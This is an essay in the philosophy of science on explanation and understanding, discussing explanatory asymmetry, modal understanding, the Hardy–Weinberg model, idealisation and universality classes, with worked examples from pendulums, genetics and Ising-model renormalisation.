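Woodward himself considers the appeal to interventions "less than fully satisfying". An intervention is itself a cause, so the definition does not help someone puzzled about why causes have a direction. People can also often tell the direction without intervening. He suggests they rely on the fact that separate causes of an effect usually vary independently. The string lengths of pendulums, for instance, are generally unrelated to local gravity, whereas their periods vary with it. If period and gravity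 together determined length, they would have to be correlated in just the way that leaves length unrelated to gravity, which would be a strange coincidence.

In *Running up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, Marc Lange and a co-author reply that any connection between such statistics and the direction of explanation is contingent at best. An example from the history of clocks supports them. In 1672 the astronomer Jean Richer took a pendulum clock from Paris to Cayenne, near the equator, where gravity is slightly weaker. It lost more than two minutes a day until he shortened the pendulum by about three millimetres. If every clock owner adjusted for local gravity in this way, pendulum length would vary with gravity and the period would not, but length and gravity would still determine the period. Woodward accepts that nothing guarantees the independence he describes. The independence is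 therefore good evidence of the direction of explanation, but the direction can hold without it.

### Direction in non-causal explanations

Without causes, it is harder to say where the direction of explanation comes from. Pexton criticises Bokulich for dropping manipulation from Woodward's account and so losing the means to locate this asymmetry. Bokulich's reply to critics who make the same point is that every non-causal account faces this challenge, which is true but does not solve the problem.

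Saatsi and Pexton respond to the problem of direction by keeping the causal requirement for particular facts, such as the length of one pendulum, and dropping it for regularities. However, their formula for the exponent in Kleiber's law can also be solved for the number of dimensions, which is b/(1 − b) if the exponent is b. An exponent of 3/4 gives three dimensions, but nobody would say that organisms are three-dimensional because of how their energy use varies with their mass. The problem therefore seems to affect explanations of regularities too.

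Lange (2019) argues in *Asymmetries as a Challenge to Counterfactual Accounts of Non-Causal Explanation* that counterfactual dependence can run both ways even where explanation runs only one way, so an account of explanation needs something besides counterfactual dependence. He finds that several recent accounts, including Woodward's and Saatsi and Pexton's, fail to supply anything that works for non-causal explanations.

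Woodward's main example is the bridges of Königsberg. The city had seven bridges connecting four areas of land, and Leonhard Euler proved that nobody could take a walk that crossed every bridge exactly once. A walker who enters an area by one bridge has to leave it by another, so every area except those where the walk begins and ends needs an even number of bridges. In Königsberg all four areas had an odd number. The layout explains why the walk was impossible, but not the reverse, even though neither causes the other.

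Woodward starts from the fact that the people who built the bridges caused the layout. If the impossibility of the walk also explained the layout, the layout would have two separate explanations that were correlated for no apparent reason. It is more plausible that the builders' decisions explain the layout and the layout explains the impossibility. Lange objected that nothing in the theory of interventions rules out a second, non-causal explanation of the layout. Woodward concedes that he must also assume that non-causal explanations obey the same principle about unexplained correlations as causal ones. He defends this assumption by arguing that it gives the right answer here and in other cases.

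This works best when something like a builder is involved. Woodward is more tentative about explaining the stability of the planets' orbits by the fact that space has three dimensions. That explanation assumes that the laws of motion and the general form of the law of gravity would have been the same in a space with more dimensions, and he has doubted that this can be checked empirically. The explanation of Kleiber's law needs a comparable assumption, that flat organisms would also have networks that waste as little energy as possible, but biologists can at least look at flatworms to check it.

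Jäntgen, in *Facing asymmetry*, proposes "quasi-interventions" for non-causal cases and accepts that one class of these cases is symmetrical. Wayne (2021), in *Explanatory asymmetry in non-causal explanation*, determines which alternatives are possible from the wider theory within which scientists give an explanation. Users of toy neural networks can mostly avoid the difficulty because they can intervene on a network's training data and weights and see what changes.

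### A predictor that gets everything right

Another objection would remain even if philosophers solved the problem of direction. Suppose engineers train a neural network on millions of timed swings until it predicts the period to within 1 per cent for every string up to five metres long, every heavy bob and every release angle up to 90 degrees. The network then shares the real pendulum's counterfactual pattern over a wider range of angles than the formula does. But someone who reads the network's answers does not seem to have learned why a one-metre pendulum takes two seconds to swing.

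The barometer, the standard example of prediction without explanation, is an easier case. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but turning its needle by hand does not cause one, so the barometer fails once the counterfactual pattern has to cover interventions. *Model and World* (Povich 2017) distinguishes explanatory models from "phenomenal" ones, which provide information about the explanandum but not about what it depends on. The barometer is phenomenal in this sense, but the trained network apparently is not, since its inputs are the things the period depends on.

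Sharing a counterfactual pattern with a target is not enough to explain it. Two identical pendulums hanging side by side behave the same way under any change made to both, yet neither explains the other. Similarly, researchers with an exact copy of a large language model can find out how the original would respond to any prompt, but they still want an explanation of its responses.

One reply is that a model explains only through what people learn from it. A user who enters string lengths of 0.25, 1 and 4 metres into the trained network will get periods of about 1, 2 and 4 seconds, and may work out that the period doubles whenever the length quadruples. The user can then answer Woodward's questions with a rule found by using the network. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External representations and scientific understanding*, similarly connect explanation and modelling by treating models as tools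 for inferring what would happen. Rice, too, thinks that models provide understanding only when scientists fit what they extract from them into what they already know. The reply is convincing for pendulums, which have only a few relevant variables, but a pattern that involves thousands of variables may have no short summary that anyone could grasp.

Craver and Kaplan would say that the trained network explains nothing because its parts do not correspond to parts of a pendulum. By the same standard, Craver denies that the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse explains the many electrical features of neurons that its inventors derived from it, because it does not accurately describe the underlying mechanism. Bokulich points out that the standard excludes strongly idealised models in general, so a defender of such models cannot use it against the trained network.

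A defender can instead point out that the derivation of the formula provides information that the trained network does not. The mass of the bob cancels because gravity pulls on a body in proportion to its mass. If an electric force F, which does not depend on mass, pulled the bob downwards in place of gravity, the mass would remain in the equation and the period would be 2π√(mL/F). A bob four times as heavy would then take twice as long to swing. The derivation therefore shows why mass is irrelevant and when it would not be, whereas a network trained on ordinary pendulums shows only that mass is irrelevant to their period. On this view, the trained network's defect is that it provides less counterfactual information, which a counterfactual theory can recognise.

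The derivation also lets us justify using the formula for pendulums that nobody has timed. In 1851 Léon Foucault hung a 67-metre pendulum in the Panthéon in Paris. The formula gives it a period of 16.4 seconds, and physicists had good reason to expect that period in advance, because the derivation doesn't require a short string. The engineers have no comparable reason to trust their network's prediction for a 67-metre string, because the longest string in its training data was five metres.

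## Can knowing what is merely possible help us understand what is actual?

Physicists knew how a 67-metre pendulum would swing before Foucault hung one, because they had derived the pendulum formula. Some philosophers think such knowledge of things that have not happened, and may never happen, is a large part of understanding.

In the introduction to *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick briefly suggested that we explain a thing by connecting it with other actual things, and understand it by placing it in a network of possibility. That network also includes its connections to things that do not exist and processes that never took place. Explaining a thing adds to our understanding of it, because whatever is actual is also possible.

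Nozick did little with the contrast. Much of his book is about how something is possible, such as how people can have free will if earlier causes determine what they do, or how they can know anything if they might be dreaming. He preferred explaining such possibilities to proving conclusions, and his remark about understanding supports that preference. He did not work out what the network contains or how to check whether a thing's place in it is correct, and he was writing about philosophy, not scientific models. Rice applies the idea to models but cites the page only in passing.

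### A fixed boxing match

Peter Lipton developed the idea in his 2009 essay "Understanding Without Explanation". According to Khalifa's *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, Lipton identified understanding with four benefits that an explanation brings: knowledge of causes, of necessity, of possibility, and of how different phenomena fit together. On this view, someone who gets one of these benefits in another way understands without an explanation. For example, a person who watches an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may see why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky but be unable to put the reason into words.

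Lipton's example for possibility is a boxing match between Able and Baker. Baker is a much better boxer, but the match is fixed, and he is going to lose on purpose in the tenth round. In the fifth round, Able knocks him out with a lucky punch. The fix did not cause Able's win, because the match ended before the tenth round. Lipton still thinks knowing about the fix helps us understand why Able won, since Able would have won even without the punch.

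Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, holds that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it. On his view, a spectator who knows about the fix but missed the fifth round does not understand why Able won. Verreault-Julien (2019) opposes the narrower view that understanding requires knowledge of causes, which only explanations can provide. Khalifa takes a position in between. He accepts that the spectator understands something, but argues that whenever people understand without an explanation, some correct explanation would give them all of that understanding and more. In this case, that explanation would include both the punch and the fix.

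Khalifa is probably right, but his claim is easy to satisfy because he can choose how much the explanation includes. The obvious causal explanation is that Able landed a lucky punch. Someone who knew only this would wrongly think that Baker would have won if the punch had missed. The spectator who knows only about the fix would not make this mistake.

The example also shows when a possibility helps explain what actually happened. Baker's dive never happened, but it is informative because he really was going to take it. If the match had been honest, a spectator could still have imagined a fix, and a fix would still have been a possible way for Able to win. But imagining it would have taught the spectator nothing about why Able did win.

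Lipton illustrates necessity with an argument of Galileo's. If heavier bodies fell faster, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow it down. But the two together weigh more than the heavy stone alone, so they should also fall faster than it does. They cannot do both, so how fast a body falls cannot depend on how heavy it is. Lipton took Galileo to understand why this must be so without having an explanation. Khalifa replies that Galileo had only ruled out a wrong explanation, and that someone who also knew what does determine how bodies fall would understand more. In *Understanding Necessarily and Understanding Actually*, Wilkenfeld (2023) examines more generally how understanding why something must be the case relates to understanding why it actually is.

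### Finding one's way among possible gases

In *Enlightening falsehoods*, Le Bihan describes the network of possibility more precisely. She says that someone has modal understanding of some phenomena if they know "how to navigate some of the possibility space" associated with those phenomena. A dependency structure is a set of factors and the relations between them. The possibility space contains every dependency structure that would produce at least some of the phenomena in some possible world, as well as the relations between these structures.

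Her main example is the behaviour of gases. In one possible world, all gases are ideal, and their internal energy comes entirely from the motion of their molecules. In another, gases obey the van der Waals equation, and part of their internal energy comes from the attraction between molecules. A student who can work out how gases behave in one of these worlds has some modal understanding of gases, and a student who can do so for both has more. The van der Waals world contributes more to this understanding because its gases share more of the behaviour of real gases.

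The student understands gases even better if she knows how the two structures are related. Adding attraction to an ideal gas allows the molecules to form a liquid, which is impossible if they don't interact. It also leads to a critical temperature, about 31 °C for carbon dioxide, above which no pressure will liquefy the gas. By comparing two worlds, neither of which is ours, the student learns that real gases condense because their molecules attract one another.

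Finally, she may know constraints that apply to the whole space. Le Bihan's example is the third law of thermodynamics, which implies that a substance's entropy approaches zero as its temperature approaches absolute zero. (Entropy measures, roughly, how many arrangements of the molecules are compatible with the substance's large-scale state.) When an ideal gas of single atoms cools from temperature T₁ to T₂ at a constant volume, its entropy falls by

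(3/2)nR ln(T₁/T₂).

Each time the temperature of an ideal gas halves, its entropy falls by the same amount, about 1.04nR. Because the temperature can halve any number of times without reaching zero, its entropy would fall without limit instead of settling at zero. So no real gas can obey the ideal gas law all the way down to absolute zero.

Such constraints are informative even when nobody knows which structure is the actual one. In Everett's version of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of an experiment occurs, each in its own world. In Bohm's version, particles always have definite positions and only one outcome occurs. Both account equally well for the non-relativistic phenomena, and at most one is true. Bell's theorem, as Le Bihan presents it, implies that any theory with single outcomes must include non-local influences, which are roughly direct effects of one place on another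 far away. Physicists learn so much from this result because showing that something is impossible requires an argument that covers every theory at once, whereas a single example is enough to show that something is possible.

### Two lakes and a flood

Rice's main example of learning from a merely possible system is the Hardy–Weinberg model of an infinite, randomly mating population. Suppose someone stocks a lake with fish, 60% of which have two copies of the gene variant A₁ and 40% of which have two copies of A₂. Each parent passes on one copy. If the fish mate at random, a young fish has a 0.6 chance of getting A₁ from its mother and the same chance of getting it from its father. The chance of two copies of A₁ is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the chance of two copies of A₂ is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A fish can get one of each in two ways, so the chance of one of each is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.

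The new share of A₁ is all the copies in the first group plus half of those in the mixed group, which is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.6. This share has not changed, so the calculation gives the same result for the next generation.

| Generation | A₁A₁ | A₁A₂ | A₂A₂ | Share of A₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.6 |
| First | 36% | 48% | 16% | 0.6 |
| Second | 36% | 48% | 16% | 0.6 |

No real lake meets the model's conditions, but the calculation still gives us true counterfactuals about real fish. For example, if the founders had included many mixed fish but the share of A₁ had still been 0.6, the first generation would have been the same, because how the founders' genes were paired makes no difference after one round of random mating.

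Another concerns populations that do not mix. Suppose two lakes have equal numbers of fish, and the share of A₁ is 0.9 in one and 0.3 in the other. The average share is 0.6, as before. Within each lake the fish mate at random, so the mixed type makes up 18 per cent of the fish in the first lake and 42 per cent in the second, or 30 per cent overall. Fish with two copies of A₂ make up 1 and 49 per cent, or 25 per cent overall. If a flood joined the lakes and all the fish mated at random, the next generation would have 48 per cent mixed fish and only 16 per cent with two copies of A₂. If having two copies caused a disease, the share of fish with the disease would fall by more than a third in one generation, although A₂ would be just as common. Geneticists also reason in reverse, treating a shortage of the mixed type as a sign that a population may consist of groups that rarely interbreed.

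The model is also a starting point for working out the effects of selection. Suppose that a disease affects only individuals with two copies of A₂, and that 1 in 10,000 has it. The share of A₂ is then 0.01, and about 1 in 50 individuals (2 × 0.99 × 0.01) are healthy carriers. If none of the affected individuals had offspring, the disease would still affect 1 in 10,201 of the next generation, because nearly all copies of A₂ are in carriers, who are not affected by this sort of selection.

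These counterfactuals, like the pendulum formula, are true only within some margin of error. If 1,000 young fish hatched after the flood, chance would typically put the number of mixed ones about 16 above or below 480. Chance would matter much more in a small pond.

Rice argues that biologists can trust such information because the model describes a hypothetical population in which certain features of real ones are absent or altered. But this does not explain why a real population, altered in the same ways, would behave as the model does. It would do so because real organisms usually pass on each of their two copies of a gene with equal probability, as biologists have established by breeding them. Some house mice are an exception. They carry a stretch of chromosome called the t haplotype, and males with one copy can pass it on to more than 90 per cent of their young. In a population of such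 mice, the shares of the variants would not stay constant even without selection, mutation, migration or drift. So biologists can apply the model to real populations because it is right about inheritance. This favours the standard view, on which a model explains through its accurate parts.

### Does understanding have to be true?

Philosophers call understanding factive if it requires most of what someone grasps about a subject to be true, and Rice thinks it is factive. On his account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they grasp correct information about what it does and does not depend on, and can fit this into a larger body of mostly true beliefs. He doesn't specify what percentage of the beliefs must be true, because some matter more than others in a given context. Someone who knows a great deal about the Roman Empire but thinks Rome is on Italy's northern border still understands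 the empire to some extent.

Rice holds that this kind of understanding improves as people grasp more correct modal information. Taken literally, this puts too much weight on the number of facts a person knows. Someone who has memorised the periods of a thousand pendulums knows a thousand facts about what would happen with different strings, but someone who knows that the period doubles when the length quadruples surely understands pendulums better. Rice also requires people to grasp how the information fits together, which helps, but he doesn't say how to weigh this against the amount of information.

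Catherine Elgin argues that understanding is not factive, because science relies on idealisations that nobody takes to be true and that are "at least partially constitutive of" the understanding it provides. She explains their value by exemplification. To exemplify a feature, a thing must both have the feature and refer to it. A paint sample exemplifies its colour but not its size, although it has both. On her view, an idealisation draws attention to a feature that it shares with the facts.

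In Elgin's view, the Hardy–Weinberg model exemplifies how genes are redistributed when evolutionary pressures are absent. Geneticists need this baseline to work out how much difference migration makes. Rice objects that evolutionary pressures are never absent, so the model exemplifies a pattern that no real population shows, and it is unclear how this helps us understand real populations. But a baseline is useful even if nothing matches it exactly. In the lakes example, the baseline was 48 per cent, and comparing it with the actual 30 per cent showed how much the separation mattered. Elgin's baseline and Rice's counterfactual are hard to tell apart here, since both concern what would happen if some influence were removed.

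Rice's objection is stronger where a model cannot have the feature in question, as an equation for a gas cannot have a temperature. Elgin accepts that many equations and diagrams cannot exemplify the properties they seem to attribute to their targets. She replies that they can still be true enough, because they are approximately true, wrong only in irrelevant respects, or wrong only in cases nobody cares about. As Rice observes, this brings her close to Strevens. It also makes her disagreement with the standard view smaller than it first appears.

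Models of the atomic nucleus are a harder test for both Elgin and Rice, because physicists have more than thirty of them and some contradict others. The liquid-drop model treats the particles in a nucleus as strongly bound to their neighbours, like the molecules in a drop of water, and helps to explain why very heavy nuclei can split, which is called fission. The shell model treats the particles as moving almost independently, and helps to explain why nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons, such as 50, are especially stable. Elgin sees no problem, since a nucleus can resemble a drop in some respects and a set of shells in others. Rice, following Margaret Morrison, replies that the models make contradictory assumptions about the same thing. He thinks physicists can still combine what they learn from the models, because correct information about what fission depends on need not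 conflict with correct information about what stability depends on.

Rice is right that inconsistent models can lead to consistent conclusions, but the contradiction in this case is less severe than it sounds. The quantum exclusion principle forbids two protons, or two neutrons, from occupying the same state. Most collisions in a stable nucleus would push particles into occupied states, so these collisions cannot happen. The particles can therefore move almost independently despite the strong forces between them. Physicists found out why each model works where it does, and their explanation is closer to Elgin's picture of one object with two sets of properties.

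Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa argue that the false part of an idealisation is merely convenient, and that only its true parts contribute to understanding. The Hardy–Weinberg model fits this view well. Assuming an infinite population saves geneticists from calculating the effects of chance, but the understanding comes from true claims, such as that chance has little effect on a large population in one generation. Rice can accept most of this, since he regards idealisations as tools for gaining understanding rather than as part of it. But unlike Sullivan and Khalifa, he doesn't think the model itself has to contain separable true parts.

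The dispute with Elgin is harder to settle, because it depends partly on what counts as part of someone's understanding. A geneticist who has learned from the model doesn't believe that any population is infinite, which supports Rice. But she may have to imagine an infinite population again to answer a new question, and then it seems artificial to deny that the idealisation is part of how she understands the subject. On either view, she understands real populations only if her answers about them are right, at least within a reasonable margin.

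### Are possibilities too cheap?

The main worry about modal accounts of understanding is that anyone can think up a possible way for something to happen, as conspiracy theorists often do. Khalifa points out that even sensible possibilities may not help, since a doctor who makes a reasonable but wrong diagnosis misunderstands why the patient is ill.

Le Bihan answers that bad theories provide very little understanding. Creationism, for instance, accounts for few of the phenomena and reveals little about the possibility space. A theory that needs a special assumption for each awkward fact also provides less understanding than one that accounts for the same facts without such assumptions. But this does not address the case of the doctor, whose diagnosis may account for all the symptoms with no special assumptions.

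For such cases Le Bihan distinguishes between understanding the world and understanding the phenomena. The world produced the phenomena in one way, but other ways were possible. In her view, someone who knows how one of these other ways would work understands the phenomena, even if they are wrong about the world. By contrast, Strevens holds that the chemists who attributed burning to a substance called phlogiston did not understand burning, although historians today may understand their theory well. Le Bihan thinks it begs the question to assume that only the actual structure can help someone understand the phenomena.

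Suppose the doctor blames bacteria for a sore throat caused by a virus. On Le Bihan's account, the doctor has some understanding of the symptoms, because bacteria could have caused them. But the antibiotics the doctor prescribes do nothing for the infection. Le Bihan could reply that the patient's response to antibiotics is another phenomenon, which the diagnosis fails to account for. But if she counts the response to every possible treatment among the phenomena, the doctor can understand them only by being right about what the patient's condition depends on, which is close to what Rice demands. If she counts only the symptoms, the doctor's understanding is of little use to the patient. Her distinction is most convincing for Everett and Bohm, whose theories predict the same experimental results.

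### How it could happen and how it did

Philosophers of science usually address the worry by distinguishing how-possibly from how-actually explanations. According to Verreault-Julien, to offer a how-possibly explanation is to claim that one thing could hold because of another, while to offer a how-actually explanation is to claim that it does. A how-possibly explanation is therefore a distinct claim, which may be true or false and needs its own evidence, rather than simply a how-actually explanation that lacks evidence.

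The answer depends largely on what "could" means. Before the test results arrive, a doctor may say that bacteria could be the cause, meaning that nothing known so far rules them out. Once the results show a virus, this is no longer true. But it is still true that Able could have won because Baker lost on purpose, although everyone knows that Baker didn't. People rule out possibilities of the doctor's kind as they learn more, but the possibility of Baker losing on purpose remains informative because it reveals something about the match.

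A how-possibly explanation is most valuable when people had good reason to think the phenomenon impossible. The Hardy–Weinberg model was valuable in this way because it showed that variation could persist, after belief in blending inheritance had given Darwin's critics a reason to think it could not. The model also became part of a how-actually explanation, since organisms do inherit genes in the way it assumes.

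Reutlinger and colleagues distinguish embedded toy models, which belong to a well-confirmed theory, from autonomous ones, which do not. They argue that embedded models yield how-actually understanding under certain conditions, but that some important autonomous models are best seen as yielding only how-possibly understanding. The two-body model of the Earth's orbit is embedded in Newtonian mechanics, which physicists can also use to calculate the effect of what the model leaves out. For example, even at its closest, Jupiter pulls on the Earth only about one 18,000th as strongly as the Sun does. Similarly, the Hardy–Weinberg model is embedded in genetics, and geneticists can calculate how much drift or migration would change its results.

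Schelling's checkerboard is autonomous, so there is no established theory for calculating the effect of adding banks or landlords. The board alone can't even establish that mild preferences could divide a real city, because it only shows what counters would do under a rule Schelling chose. Whether residents could behave similarly depends on facts about them, such as which streets they would move to and whether they could afford to live there.

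## What is a universality class, and how is membership shown?

No established theory supports Schelling's checkerboard, so anyone who uses it as a guide to a real city needs another reason to trust it. Rice offers one that could apply to badly distorted models in general, which is that the model and its target may belong to the same universality class. A universality class is a set of systems that differ in their details but behave alike on a large scale. Physicists developed the idea for magnets and fluids, but a random walk is the simplest example.

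### Adding up random steps

Suppose a walker tosses a coin before every step and goes one metre east for heads and one metre west for tails. The variance of a step (its average squared distance from the mean) is 1. The variances of independent steps add, so the variance of the walker's position after N steps is N. The typical spread is the square root of N, or 10 metres after 100 steps and 20 metres after 400.

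Another walker might take steps of any length up to 1.73 metres in either direction, all equally likely. Yet another might go 3 metres east one time in ten and a third of a metre west the other nine times. These steps also have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, so the spreads are again 10 and 20 metres. By the central limit theorem, the final positions of all these walkers also approach the same bell curve, with about 68 per cent of walkers within one spread of the start and 95 per cent within two.

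*Renormalization Group and Probability Theory* derives the theorem by repeating one operation, which adds two independent steps and divides the sum by √2. The division keeps the variance at 1, but the shape of the distribution changes. The lopsided walker's steps have a skewness (the average of the cubed step) of 2.67, whereas a bell curve has a skewness of zero. Each round divides the skewness by √2, so after ten rounds, which combine 1,024 steps, it is 0.08. The bell curve is a fixed point, meaning that the operation leaves it unchanged.

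Some kinds of step do not lead to the bell curve. If a lamp one metre from a long, straight wall points at it at a random angle, the position of the spot of light has a Cauchy distribution. Half of the spots are within a metre of the point nearest the lamp, but when the beam is almost parallel to the wall the spot can be kilometres away, and the variance is infinite. Amir (2019), in *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem*, shows that the sum of N Cauchy steps has the same distribution as one step, but N times as wide. Half of the walkers who take such steps are therefore within 100 metres of the start after 100 steps, and half are within 400 metres after 400 steps. Their spread quadruples over that time, while that of the other walkers doubles. Very long steps cause this faster spread, and there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one of the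 first 100 steps is longer than 100 metres.

The Cauchy walkers belong to a different class. If the operation divides the sum of two steps by 2 instead of √2, the Cauchy distribution becomes a fixed point. *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* (Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues, 2010) obtains a family of fixed points by changing the divisor in this way, and studies which distributions each one attracts.

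Showing that a walk belongs to the bell-curve class requires evidence that its steps have finite variance and are at least nearly independent, but the exact distribution of the steps doesn't need to be known. Rice overstates the generality of the central limit theorem when he writes that any random and independent sample will approximate the normal curve. The theorem concerns sums and averages. A random sample of household incomes has a long tail of rich households, however large the sample. People's heights roughly follow a bell curve because many small and largely independent influences add up in each person, and establishing this explanation required evidence about people.

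### Magnets and fluids near their critical points

The parts of a magnet are not independent, so the central limit theorem does not apply to them directly. Boghosian recounts in *Lattice Gases and Cellular Automata* that the physicist Wilhelm Lenz proposed a simple model of a magnet in 1920 and gave it to his student Ernst Ising to solve. The Ising model is a regular grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. The coupling K measures this tendency relative to the temperature, so K is large when the magnet is cold. Two neighbours isolated from the other spins are e^(2K) times as likely to agree as to differ, which is 1.65 times if K is 0.25 and 7.4 times if K is 1.

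On a grid of two or more dimensions, the spins lose their overall alignment at a definite critical temperature, T_c. Just below it, the magnetisation M, which measures how far the spins pointing one way outnumber the others, follows a power law:

M ∝ ((T_c − T)/T_c)^β.

The number β is called a critical exponent. If β is 1/2, M halves when the temperature gets four times closer to T_c, and if β is 1/3, the temperature has to get eight times closer.

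Fluids behave in a similar way. A liquid is denser than its vapour, but the difference disappears at a critical temperature, which is 17 °C for xenon and −229 °C for neon. In 1945 the chemist Edward Guggenheim plotted density against temperature for eight fluids, with both quantities expressed as fractions of their critical values, and the points fell close to a single curve. *Simple models and understanding in science* (Malik, 2021) presents his graph as an illustration of universality. Near the critical point, the difference in density follows the same law as the magnetisation, with β at about 1/3.

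This graph alone is weaker evidence of universality than it looks. Guggenheim's fluids consist of small, simple molecules with similar forces between them, and their curves coincide even far from the critical point. Van der Waals's equation, rescaled in the same way, also gives a single curve for all fluids, but with the wrong exponent, 1/2. Some very different systems have the same exponent as fluids, which is more surprising. Rodriguez (2021), in *Idealizations and Analogies*, gives two examples with β of about 0.33: magnets whose spins can point only along one axis, and alloys of two elements whose atoms go from an ordered arrangement to a random one.

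The exponent of 1/2 comes from mean-field theory, which treats each spin as responding to the average of all the others. This gives the equation M = tanh(M T_c/T). For small x, tanh x is approximately x − x³/3, and solving for M just below T_c gives

M ≈ √(3(T_c − T)/T_c).

The calculation ignores how spins align in patches, which come in every size near the critical temperature. The Ising model includes these patches, and physicists have calculated its β in three dimensions to be about 0.326. This is close to the measured values, even though the model misrepresents the cause of magnetism, which is a quantum effect.

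| System | β | Times closer to T_c for M to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional Ising model | 1/8 | 256 |
| Three-dimensional Ising model | about 0.326 | about 8.4 |
| Fluids, one-axis magnets, two-element alloys | about 0.33 | about 8 |
| Three-dimensional Heisenberg model | about 0.36 | about 7 |
| Mean-field theory | 1/2 | 4 |

Rodriguez explains that if the forces are short-range, the exponents depend essentially only on the number of dimensions of space and the number of components of the order parameter. The order parameter is the quantity that is zero on one side of the transition and nonzero on the other, such as the magnetisation M in a magnet, the difference in density in a fluid or the degree of order in an alloy. The magnetisation has one component in the Ising model and three in the Heisenberg model, where a spin can point in any direction. By contrast, MIT OpenCourseWare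 notes that allowing each spin more than two values, such as −1, 0 and 1, leaves the model in the Ising class, because the symmetry between up and down remains.

### One step of renormalisation

Physicists explain universality classes by renormalisation, repeatedly averaging out small-scale detail and rescaling what is left. MIT's lecture notes *The Niemeijer–van Leeuwen Cumulant Approximation* include a version simple enough to follow with a calculator, the Migdal–Kadanoff approximation.

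Take three spins in a row and remove the middle one. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to a weight, to which each pair of neighbours contributes a factor of e^K if they agree and e^(−K) if they differ. If the outer spins agree with each other, the middle one agrees with both or with neither, and the weights of these two cases add up to e^(2K) + e^(−2K). If the outer spins differ, the middle one agrees with exactly one of them whichever way it points, and the total is 1 + 1 = 2. The outer spins are therefore (e^(2K) + e^(−2K))/2 times as likely to agree as to differ, and this expression is called cosh 2K. A direct coupling K′ between them would make the ratio e^(2K′). Removing the middle spin thus has the same effect as replacing the two couplings with a single one of strength

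K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K.

On a square grid, removing spins also creates new couplings, along diagonals and among groups of four. The approximation avoids this by moving couplings first. To keep every second spin in each direction, it takes the couplings that do not lie on a line between kept spins and shifts them onto those that do, which doubles the latter from K to 2K. Removing the spins in between then gives

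K′ = ½ ln cosh 4K.

The result is a grid with twice the spacing and a quarter of the spins, to which the same step can apply again. Here are the first five steps from two starting values:

```
0.25 → 0.217 → 0.168 → 0.106 → 0.044 → 0.008
0.35 → 0.383 → 0.442 → 0.552 → 0.764 → 1.182
```

In the first row, the coupling shrinks toward zero. On a large scale, the magnet consists of blocks that hardly affect one another, as it does above the critical temperature. In the second row, the coupling grows, so the blocks align. A coupling of about 0.305, between the two starting values, stays the same after each step. At this fixed point, the magnet looks the same on every scale, and its value is the approximation's estimate of the critical coupling.

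The fixed point also provides a critical exponent. The correlation length ξ is roughly the size of the largest patches, and near the critical temperature it grows as

ξ ∝ |T − T_c|^(−ν).

Each step doubles the grid spacing, so ξ measured in grid spacings halves. Near the fixed point, each step also multiplies the distance from 0.305 by the slope of the formula, which is 2 tanh(4 × 0.305), or about 1.68. A magnet 1.68 times as far from the critical point therefore has half the correlation length, so 1.68^ν = 2 and ν is about 1.34. The starting value of K does not affect this calculation, which is why magnets that start out differently can have the same exponent.

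The approximation's numbers are poor. In the exact solution, which Lars Onsager found in the 1940s, the critical coupling is 0.441 and ν is 1. A square Ising grid with K = 0.35 is therefore disordered, although the approximation predicts that it is ordered. The University of Tokyo's *Statistical Mechanics I* (2025) removes the spins before moving the couplings, which puts the fixed point at 0.609, too high instead of too low, but leaves the exponent unchanged. *Another Monte Carlo Renormalization Group Algorithm* uses simulations of small grids instead and gets values of ν between 0.99 and 1.03. The MIT notes add that the Migdal–Kadanoff formula, though only a rough approximation for the square grid, is exact for certain artificial grids called hierarchical lattices.

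### Relevant and irrelevant parameters

A more accurate calculation tracks the new couplings, so it represents a magnet by many numbers, all of which change at each step. Near a fixed point, each step multiplies a small deviation by a factor that depends on the kind of deviation. Physicists call a parameter relevant if its factor is greater than 1 and irrelevant if it is less than 1. After ten steps, a factor of 1.68 makes a deviation 178 times as large, while a factor of a half makes it about a thousand times smaller. For the Ising model, the relevant parameters are the temperature and any external magnetic field.

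A parameter that is irrelevant in this sense can still change the critical temperature, as adding a weak diagonal coupling does. But once T is measured from the new critical temperature, the remaining effect of the coupling dies out on large scales. Similarly, the critical coupling is 0.441 on a square grid and 0.275 on a triangular one, but ν is exactly 1 on both. The shape of the grid is therefore a difference-maker for the critical temperature but not for the exponent.

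Strictly, a universality class consists of all the systems that flow to the same fixed point when their relevant parameters are at their critical values. Nobody can carry out the full calculation for real xenon, so physicists argue from the number of dimensions, the symmetry and the range of the forces, and check the result by measuring exponents. A match in one exponent is weak evidence, because 0.33 and 0.36 are easy to confuse in a rough measurement. But the exponents are related by equations such as α + 2β + γ = 2, where α is the exponent for a fluid's heat capacity and γ is the exponent for its compressibility. Rodriguez notes that such equations leave only two exponents independent, so a system that matches a class in those two must also match it in the others.

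### Particles on a hexagonal grid

One of Rice's main examples from physics, the lattice gas automaton, is a model of flowing fluids. Each site on its grid has six neighbours and can hold up to six particles, no more than one heading in each direction. At every time step, all particles move to the next site in their direction and then follow these rules:

- If exactly two particles meet head-on, they leave in opposite directions along one of the other two lines through the site, chosen at random.
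- If exactly three particles meet at 120 degrees to one another, they go back the way they came.
- In all other cases, the particles pass straight through.

No real molecules behave like this. But as long as the flow is slow, the particles' density and velocity, averaged over large blocks of sites, closely follow the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use for water and air.

This works only if collisions conserve the number of particles and their total momentum, as in a real fluid, and no other such quantity. Head-on collisions alone would also conserve momentum separately along each of the grid's three directions. *Lattice gas simulations of dynamical geometry in two dimensions* (2010) explains that the three-particle collisions prevent this.

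The grid also needs enough symmetry. On a square grid, large-scale flow depends on its direction relative to the grid, as Boghosian describes for sound waves in an early model. This happens because the equations for the averages contain sums over the grid's directions, such as the sum of cos⁴ of the angle between each direction and the flow. On a square grid, this sum is 2 for a flow along a grid line and 1 for a flow at 45 degrees. On the hexagonal grid, it is 2.25 in every flow direction, so the grid's directions disappear from the equations.

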